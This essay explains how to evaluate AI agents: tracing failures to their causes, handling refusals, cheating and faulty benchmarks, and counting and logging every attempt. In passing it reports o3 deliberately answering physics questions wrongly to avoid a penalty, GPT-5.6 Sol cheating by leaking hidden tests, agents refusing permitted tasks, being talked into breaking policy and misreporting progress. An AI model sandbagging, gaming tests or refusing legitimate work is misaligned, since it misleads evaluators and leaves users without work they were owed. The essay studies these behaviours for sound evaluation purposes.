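The evaluator should look for the first step from which the agent did not recover. This is often not its first mistake, because agents make errors frequently and correct many of them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that on two benchmarks of scientific work, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they succeeded.

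In the bakery's case, the agent mistyped a postcode early on and corrected it. At action 210, the website rejected the insurance certificate. The agent uploaded the same file six more times, then gave up and never reached the payment page. The postcode error is irrelevant and the missing payment resulted from the rejected certificate, so the rejection is the step to investigate. The evaluator needs to know whether the agent tried to complete that step, whether it was allowed to proceed and whether its tools worked.

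Models don't always say when they are refusing a task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, some models ended the task abruptly and others stopped engaging with it, and both behaviors counted as ordinary failures. An agent's actions are therefore better evidence of whether it tried than what it wrote. For example, an agent that promises to upload a certificate but spends the next hour tidying its notes hasn't attempted the upload.

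A rule can be hard to spot because it may not appear in the log. If the city accepts certificates only from registered brokers, it would reject this one no matter who uploaded it.

Broken tools can be just as hard to detect. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.9% of tool calls in one test failed although the system had recorded a successful delivery. In the bakery's case, the evaluator can upload the file by hand to see whether the upload works.

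If the agent tried, had permission and had working tools, the evaluator can provisionally call a failed run a capability failure. Because this label depends on ruling out other explanations, an evaluator who checks carelessly for broken tools will count too many capability failures.

The evaluator next changes only the suspected cause and runs the task again. If the evaluator suspects that the website rejects large files, they shrink the file and leave everything else alone, ideally starting from a copy of the machine saved just before action 210. If they also rewrote the instructions and doubled the time limit, a success would not show which change mattered. The evaluator also needs a few unchanged reruns, because an agent that failed once may succeed the next time by luck.

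Kirgis and colleagues report that the research group Transluce similarly raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Some of the failures were evidently caused by the missing software rather than a lack of skill.

Sometimes a rerun is impossible because the website has changed or the company has withdrawn the model. If the evaluator can't tell from the evidence which of two causes is right, they should record the run as unresolved and keep it in the total. Evaluators who have to pick a cause will be tempted to pick the one that supports the main result they want to report.

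### More than one cause

Suppose the city's website did have a size limit, stated in small print below the upload button. The run would have succeeded if the limit had been removed, or if the agent had read the page and compressed the file. The evaluator should record both the limit and the missed notice as causes. A bakery owner choosing an agent will care that it missed the notice, while someone comparing it with an agent tested on another website needs to know about the limit.

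A run can also have more than one cause of failure. With a smaller file, the agent might get past the upload and then pay the wrong fee. The upload problem would then have kept evaluators from seeing a capability failure, and fixing the website alone would not have produced a permit.

A model can fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly. Nobody could have distinguished this from ignorance by reading only the answers.

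### Four success rates from the same 20 attempts

Now suppose the evaluator makes 20 attempts to get the bakery's permit, with these results, which are also invented.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Success without help | 8 |
| Success after a person solved a CAPTCHA | 2 |
| Capability failure, such as paying the wrong fee | 4 |
| Refusal to enter the owner's identity number | 3 |
| Rule block, because the city wanted the owner to sign in person | 2 |
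| Crash of the test machine | 1 |

The evaluator could truthfully report any of four success rates.

Eight of 20 is 40%, which is the right figure for an owner who wants to hand over the job and hear nothing more until the permit arrives. The reason for a failure doesn't matter to that owner, because any failure leaves them without a permit.

Counting the two successes with help gives 10 of 20, or 50%, which is the success rate an owner could expect if someone stayed near the computer. This rate is also closer to the upper bound that open-world evaluations are meant to find, if the helper only solved the CAPTCHA and did not also correct the fee.

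Excluding the three refusals, two rule blocks and one crash leaves 14 attempts, of which 10 (71%) succeeded. This is the agent's success rate, with incidental help, when it is willing, permitted and properly equipped.

Finally, the evaluator could assume that all six of those attempts would have succeeded, which gives 16 of 20, or 80%. The agent never achieved this rate, but a safety team might want it as an upper bound on how often the agent would have succeeded if somebody had removed every obstacle.

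The 71% leaves out six attempts, which gives the same result as assuming they would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 14. There may be good reason to doubt that assumption. If the website asks for the identity number on its last page, the agent had done nearly everything else before the three refusals, so 71% is probably too low. But if the test machine crashed because the agent had opened 90 browser tabs, the crash was partly the agent's fault, and leaving it out overstates the agent's ability.

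Excluding refused attempts from the score also rewards agents for refusing. An agent that refused 19 attempts and succeeded at one would score 100%. And when two agents refuse different attempts, their scores cover different sets of attempts, so an agent that refuses the hardest versions of a task can outscore a more capable one.

Without more testing, the evaluator can give only a range for the success rate with help and no obstacles, from 50% if all six attempts would have failed to 80% if all would have succeeded. The evaluator should publish the counts alongside any percentage so that readers can calculate rates themselves. For example, someone who considers the CAPTCHA part of the job would count the two helped attempts as failures, which lowers the rate from 71% to 57%.

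### Testing with the safeguards off

The three refusals are the easiest of the six cases to investigate if the developer cooperates. Developers train models to decline certain requests and add separate programs that monitor a conversation and block parts of it. An evaluator can ask for a version without some of these safeguards and give it the same task. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to both the final model and a version it calls "railfree", but it does not explain which safeguards were missing.

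If the evaluator reruns the bakery's three refused attempts this way and all three succeed, the success rate becomes 13 of 17, or 76%. If the agent tries all three and can't complete them, the rate becomes 10 of 17, or 59%, which means the agent had refused work it couldn't do.

Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone might achieve by getting around them, which matters for dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks. Testing the released model shows what customers will get. A company that advertised a shopping assistant using results from the unprotected version would exaggerate its usefulness, while judging the risk of cyberattacks only from the released version would mean relying on the safeguards to hold.

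Nobody can simply switch off a habit that a model learned in training, so the developer may have to supply a differently trained model, which could differ in other ways. Evaluators also have to keep such a model in a closed environment, because the removed safeguards were there to prevent real harm. Removing safeguards doesn't change other people's rules, so the city would still require the bakery owner to sign in person.

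### Reading logs by the thousand

One person can read 20 logs, but a benchmark can produce thousands. METR sorted about 150 failures of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by cause. The UK AI Security Institute had 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, which is far more than a small team could read closely.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for larger collections of logs. The evaluator defines the purpose of the analysis, organises the logs, reads some of them and narrows the question. The evaluator then builds a scanner, which is any automatic method for finding a pattern, from a keyword search to a language model with written instructions. The last two steps are to check the scanner against human judgment and analyse the results statistically.

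They illustrate the method with refusals. Models had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises. By reading some of the logs, the team found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways. The team then had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories:

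- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to solve the task
- partial refusal, where it declines at some point but makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without explicitly declining
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never attempts the task

The team decided against stopping at the first sign of refusal, although that would have been cheaper, because some models refuse at first and then comply. If such an agent later fails, the early refusal may be unrelated to the failure.

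The scanner also made mistakes. In early trials, it sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to have people label a sample of transcripts, including some that the scanner did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. They also recommend dealing with faults in the environment before drawing conclusions about the agent.

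They removed incomplete runs before the analysis, which is reasonable when looking for refusals. But crashed runs are usually incomplete, so an evaluator who copied this step when studying failures could delete much of the evidence that the environment was broken.

### An airline benchmark with 25 faulty tasks

The company Sierra designed τ-bench Airline to test whether agents can work in customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings while following a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the results of 13 models using the estimated chance that five attempts at the same task would all succeed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score only 33%, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

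The models averaged 20.8%, but the team found faults in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. In nine of them, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the remaining eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grading. One tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

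The models averaged 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, so the original score of 20.8% on all 50 tasks was nearly 50% too low. The faults had made success almost impossible. The original score is equivalent to complete success on 10.4 tasks, and the sound tasks account for 10 of those. The 25 faulty tasks contributed the other 0.4, which is a success rate of 1.6%.

The team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing hard tasks will raise any score, so the correction depends on the evidence that the tasks were faulty. That evidence is fairly strong, because researchers at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of their work only after finishing their own analysis. The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, and both found faults in the same 20. Removing only those 20 would still raise the average to between 33% and 35%.

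AI judges were too quick to blame the benchmark. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, but the team's own review found no fault in 12 of GPT-5's and nine of Sonnet's. This happened even though the judges had been told to check the agent's conduct first, and to blame the benchmark only if the agent had neither broken the policy nor ignored the customer's requests. This rule counts a failure with mixed causes against the agent, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid making excuses for it.

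Other features of the benchmark make scores too high. In 2025, researchers found that an agent that did nothing earned credit on τ-bench Airline, because declining the customer's request was sometimes correct. An agent that refused to take part could therefore pass some tasks without understanding the policy. The corrected average may still include some of this credit, since in 13 of the 25 sound tasks the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. Evaluators could measure the effect by running a do-nothing agent on the same tasks and publishing its score beside the others.

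Kirgis and colleagues used those 13 tasks to measure how often customers could talk an agent into breaking the rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The UK AI Security Institute warns more generally that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

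### What 21,730 runs reveal about failure

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. Its detailed figures on why agents fail come from a language model that inspected only 1,634 runs, on three benchmarks, using written criteria.

Agents encountered at least one barrier in the environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These barriers didn't necessarily cause the failures, because an agent may have got around a barrier and failed later for another reason. On two of the three benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks, and they may also have encountered a barrier in some of these runs. To find out how many agents would have succeeded without the barriers, someone would have to remove them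 and rerun the tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the runs that the language model had flagged. This check can find false alarms but not barriers that the model missed, so the true share of failed runs with a barrier could be higher.

An environment can also be faulty without anything crashing. One benchmark told agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, and the benchmark treated the explanation as an answer. They lost accuracy because the two sets of instructions conflicted.

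The logs also showed that an agent supplied with τ-bench's official code had examples from the test itself in its prompt, which could inflate its score and made its results worthless. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded that agent from the analysis.

### What to do with attempts that cheat

Cheating doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

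METR again estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

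The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, although both come from the same attempts. The lower estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The higher one would mean the model could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model can complete within the rules. The resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the work honestly. If cheating counts as success, the estimate measures only the model's ability to pass by any means, which is a different skill from solving the task.

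Excluding the cheating has the same weakness as excluding the bakery's refusals, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The interval's upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the 71-hour estimate is very imprecise.

METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and repeating the same tasks. If the model then solved them honestly, the earlier cheating had hidden real ability. Clearer instructions would be worth testing separately, because METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

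METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Traders with sliders

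Agents can also behave badly because of how somebody set them up. Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group studied two of the group's own services, in which AI agents trade cryptocurrency for users. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. In the second, studied from June to August, most accounts traded with simulated money at live prices. Users of both set five sliders, including one for risk and one for how often to trade, and wrote a strategy in their own words.

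The agents in the later service lost money. In mid-August, they made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The services' design influenced much of what the agents did, so these results alone don't show that the models are bad at trading.

For example, each agent in the later service saw a list of the three cryptocurrencies that had risen most. Agents bought or bet against the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although Barton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two coins' market conditions. They call this their one clean causal result. If agents seem to favor coins that have just risen too much, the list is part of the reason.

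The two services also handled conflicting instructions in opposite ways. In the earlier one, the sliders overrode the written strategy. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded somewhat more if their users insisted on it in writing, but the slider still limited their trading. In the later service, the written strategy routinely overrode the frequency slider. An agent that trades constantly on a low setting may therefore be following its user's written strategy, and an evaluator would have to know which instruction was supposed to take priority before calling this a failure.

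Some of the agents' apparent recklessness was caused by a broken tool. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no automatic order to limit losses because the tool had hit a quota and did not try again. Anyone who looked only at the trades could have blamed the agents for taking unprotected risks.

The researchers also tested the effect of changing only the model, by giving three leading models the same 416 situations saved from the live service. The models' decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality. Replacing the model would therefore probably not have rescued the service, but the test can't show whether all three models traded equally badly or the situations left too little room for a better decision.

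Better settings would not have been enough either. An automatic rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, but none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried made the trading profitable.

All these findings come from the company that built the services, and the raw records are private because they contain information that could identify users. The effect of the sliders is less certain than the effect of the list. Agents took larger positions relative to their money when users chose a higher risk setting, but those users may also have written bolder strategies. The company could separate the effect of the sliders from that of the strategies by randomly assigning slider settings to some of the simulated accounts, which would put nobody's money at risk.

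## Recording and counting every attempt

All the success rates for the bakery's permit depended on knowing that there were 20 attempts. If the evaluator had run another 20 that all failed, and left them out, the reported success rate of 40% should have been 20%.

Hidden attempts are even more misleading when only a single success is reported. If an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The failures can go unreported without anyone being dishonest. For example, twenty people at a company might each try the task once, and only those whose agents succeeded would think the result worth writing up.

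Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Readers also can't calculate a success rate for AI-written papers when developers don't disclose their rejected submissions.

### What to settle before the first run

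An evaluator can prevent much of this by writing down the task, the test for success, the budget, the stopping rule and the permitted help before the first run.

For the bakery, success might mean that the city's website lists the permit as issued. This criterion is safer than relying on the agent's claim that it has finished, and it stops the evaluator from deciding afterwards that a nearly complete application was good enough. The budget should cover time and money, and state the prices used to convert tokens into dollars. If the plan allows people to help only by solving CAPTCHAs and someone also corrects the fee, readers can see that this went beyond the plan.

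The stopping rule is easy to overlook, but it can bias the reported success rate. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent until it succeeds once, then reports the share of attempts that succeeded. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rate will average about 26%, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance removes this bias.

Open-ended tasks produce surprises, so evaluators will sometimes have to change the plan. When they do, they should record the date, the reason and which results they had already seen.

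### A record for every start

The record should begin when the agent starts, because once a run has ended, its result can influence whether anyone records it. Dry runs, crashes, abandoned runs and restarts all need an entry. The invented entry below is for the bakery attempt in which the test machine crashed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start | Number 17, on 3 November at 09:12 |
| Purpose, decided beforehand | Counted attempt |
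| Agent | Model A, October version, in scaffold B 2.3 with default settings |
| Task | Get a street-market permit through the city's website |
| Test for success | The website lists the permit as issued |
| Budget and stopping rule | Stop at $40 in model fees or after six hours |
| Permitted help | Solving CAPTCHAs |
| Help given | One CAPTCHA, at 09:50 |
| Result | No permit |
| How it ended | The test machine crashed at 10:37 with 90 browser tabs open |
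| Cause | Environment failure, though a second reader partly blames the agent |
| Cost | $11 in model fees and 25 minutes of staff time |
| Link to other starts | Start 18 was a new attempt from the original instructions |
| Evidence | Action trace, emails from the city, copy of the machine's disk |

Suppose the bakery's 20 attempts came from 24 starts. Of the other four starts, three were dry runs, and the evaluator abandoned one after noticing that the instructions gave the wrong fee. None of these four belongs in the success rate, but readers should still know about them. Otherwise, an evaluator could relabel a failed attempt as a dry run, or a successful dry run as an attempt.

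Dry runs can also affect which agent gets tested. Before their study of AI research, Kirgis and colleagues tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic in dry runs and chose Claude Opus 4.8 because it did best. Choosing the best model made sense because they were looking for the upper bound, and it makes the two rejections more convincing. If the graders had accepted a paper, readers would have needed to know how many models the team had tried first.

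A restart that returns the agent to its saved files continues the same attempt, as when the CRUX team restarted OpenClaw during the App Store run. A restart from the original instructions is a new attempt. An evaluator who treats new attempts as continuations could report three failures and one success as a single success with technical problems.

### Three records of the same run

The evidence should come from more than one place because an agent's own report can be wrong. An agent may say that it has emailed an invoice when the message never left, or when the invoice has the wrong total. *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 tasks by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), keeps three separate records of each run:

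- an action trace, with the agent's tool calls and what came back
- service logs, in which the simulated email, calendar and customer-database services record the requests they receive
- a snapshot of the final state, including the files that the agent produced

For the invoice, the trace shows whether the agent tried to send the email, the service log shows whether the request arrived, and the snapshot shows what the invoice contains. Software collects this evidence outside the agent's view and adds the answer key only after the agent has stopped.

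Ye and colleagues tested an AI judge without the service logs and snapshots. The judge saw the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the official grader's code. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading had found (44%). It also missed 15 of 118 problems with how agents handled errors. Two people then reviewed each disputed case without knowing which method had flagged it, and a final ruling settled any disagreement between them. The final decisions matched the full grading in all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 others.

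The 44% is based on only 27 violations, so the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. The figure also doesn't isolate the value of the extra records, because the full grading used fixed rules to detect safety violations, while the judge sometimes excused conduct that appeared in the transcript. Giving the judge all three records would show how many violations it still missed. The full grading isn't perfect either. The human reviewers checked 50 cases in which both methods had found nothing wrong, and disagreed with that result in two.

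*Claw-Eval* simulates its services, so the evaluators own the service logs. In an open-world evaluation, those logs usually belong to someone else, such as Apple or the city. The evaluator can still save confirmation emails and the account's history, and check the outcome on a page that the agent can't edit.

### At least once or every time

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. With five attempts, the two measures can differ greatly.

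| Success rate per attempt | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 77% |

To have a 90% chance of succeeding five times in a row, an agent would need to succeed about 98% of the time.

Pass@k is more useful when someone can easily check the results and keep the best one, as with a proof that a computer can verify. Pass^k suits customer service better, because succeeding with one customer doesn't make up for failing another.

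Evaluators have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts, and putting the observed success rate straight into pᵏ gives too high an answer on average. In their study of the airline benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by calculating the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimated pass^5 is 22%, compared with 33% from the simple formula.

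### When attempts are not independent

If the city's website is down for a day, every attempt that day will fail for the same reason. An agent that keeps its notes may do better each time, as Claude Code did in FINCosmos when it had memory. An app reviewer who has just seen one breathing app may be less patient with the next.

The formulas also give wrong results when applied to an average over tasks of different difficulty. In *Claw-Eval*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.4% of the text-based tasks at least once in three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, that would imply a success rate of 44% per attempt and a pass^3 of about 9%. The actual pass^3 was 70.4%. The model passed about 70% of the tasks every time, failed about 18% every time and had mixed results on 12%. The average conceals this pattern, so evaluators should publish results for each task.

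Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has an older example from mathematics. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. It solved four of them both times, so it solved eight different problems in total. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, the two runs would typically have had at most one solved problem in common. The runs used different software, so they were not exact repeats.

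### What a few attempts can show

One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 100%. Five failures in five attempts give an interval from 0% to about 52%, so the agent might still succeed half the time. Even the bakery's eight unaided successes in 20 attempts give an interval from 19% to 64%.

A single success proves that something is possible, as long as it didn't depend on a leaked answer or an unrecorded hint. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's recent contributions to research mathematics as an "existence proof" and says that several questions remain.

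Showing that an agent is reliable takes many more runs. It would need about 35 successes in a row before the interval excluded success rates below 90%. If each run cost as much and took as long as the App Store run, 35 consecutive runs would cost about $35,000 and take almost a year.

A single failure is weak evidence of the limit of an agent's ability, because the agent may have been unlucky or had a poor scaffold. Repeated failures under the same conditions make bad luck a less likely explanation, but they can't show what the agent would do with a larger budget. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators who report a best-case result also report the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, where they can.

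### Two solved problems or five

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports both a fixed-budget score and the results of many extra attempts. The benchmark has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts only a proof of the exact statement or its negation, which leaves little room to argue about what counts as success.

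In the official run, five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra alone, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

The last column below gives the 95% interval for Astra's success rate on each problem. The intervals are rough because they treat all attempts as alike.

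| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 7% to 93% |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 54% to 100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 40% to 100% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1% to 91% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1% to 91% |

The official score of two out of 68, or 3%, is the better figure for comparing models, because every model had the same problems and nominally the same limits. It also gives a mathematician some idea of what to expect from spending $300 on a similar problem. The five solutions are better evidence of what Astra can achieve when someone spends more. They don't show that Astra's lead over the other models would grow, since the others had no extra attempts.

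The failures make the successes easier to interpret. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that it found three distinct arguments for each. It solved problems 548 and 571 only once each, and those successes may have been lucky.

The official run also had a budgeting error. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed problem 1 from the score, because Astra had spent $405 disproving it. The correction was fair, but it could not fully recreate the intended test. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and Astra might have worked differently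 if the tool had shown the true figure.

Astra first solved problem 1 in the official run, so the extra attempts added only problems 548 and 571, although they account for most of the $220,000. The reported cost of the official run, roughly $20,000, seems too low. It matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but 65 of them ran to the mistaken limit and cost at least $545 each, or more than $35,000 in total.

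Adamczewski and Bloom explain the pricing error in a footnote, but the announcement doesn't mention it. They note in another footnote that the count of extra attempts excludes those cut short by infrastructure failures, but they don't give the number excluded. So even this unusually open account is an incomplete record of the attempts.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The page lists the official run, Epoch AI's other attempts and outside solutions separately. Combining them would give a success rate of 25%, but the attempts had no common budget and their total number is unknown.

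### Measuring reliability

Repeated attempts also show how consistent an agent is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks. Their 12 metrics cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially but reliability only slightly.

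One metric gives each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs of a task have the same result and 0.36 if four of them succeed. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Five runs are too few to measure inconsistency well. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2. Outsiders could find a mistake in how an earlier draft calculated this metric because the formula was public, and they did.

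Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning.

Rabanser and colleagues' finding about faulty tools seems to conflict with *Claw-Eval*, but the two studies used different fault rates and metrics. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye and colleagues made up to 60% of calls to the simulated services fail or respond slowly. Pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points, while pass@3 hardly changed. Rabanser and colleagues used a fault rate of 20% and measured average accuracy, which is less sensitive than pass^3. If an agent's success rate drops from 95% to 90%, its average accuracy falls by five points and its pass^3 by about 13.

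Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, so other agents may have different weaknesses. Their method is also hard to apply to open-world evaluations, because it would require opening the same boutique five times. An evaluator could instead save a copy of the shop agent just before a customer asks for a discount and run that decision repeatedly.

### When evaluators can't publish the logs

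Outsiders need logs to check a table of attempts. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues say that a log should include the agent's instructions and tools, and the grader's criteria and decision, as well as the agent's actions. Without the instructions, for example, a reader can't tell whether a shortcut broke a rule.

There are often good reasons to withhold some of this. A shop agent's logs may contain customers' messages and details of workers' absences. A company's logs can reveal trade secrets, such as how its scaffold works. Some logs, like those of the TabPFN run, could disclose unpublished research. Published logs can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then pass the same test from memory.

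Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. Removing names protects most customers, but anyone who knows a shop with three employees could still work out which one was always late. Removing the customers' messages as well would hide how they talked the agent into a discount. Controlled access preserves this evidence, but the public then has to trust the independent evaluators, so whoever ran the test should name them and have no veto over their conclusions.

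For unpublished research, the simplest remedy is to release the logs when the paper comes out. Keeping logs out of training data is harder because nobody can reliably withdraw a log once it is public. Epoch AI plans to exclude any Erdős problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. This works only while enough problems remain, and a quarter of the original set had solutions by late October.

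Evaluators who can't release their logs can usually still publish a table with the date, cost, help and outcome of each run they started. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of each log as soon as the run ends. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it would almost certainly change if anyone edited the log. A reviewer who gets access months later can therefore use it to check that the log is the original.
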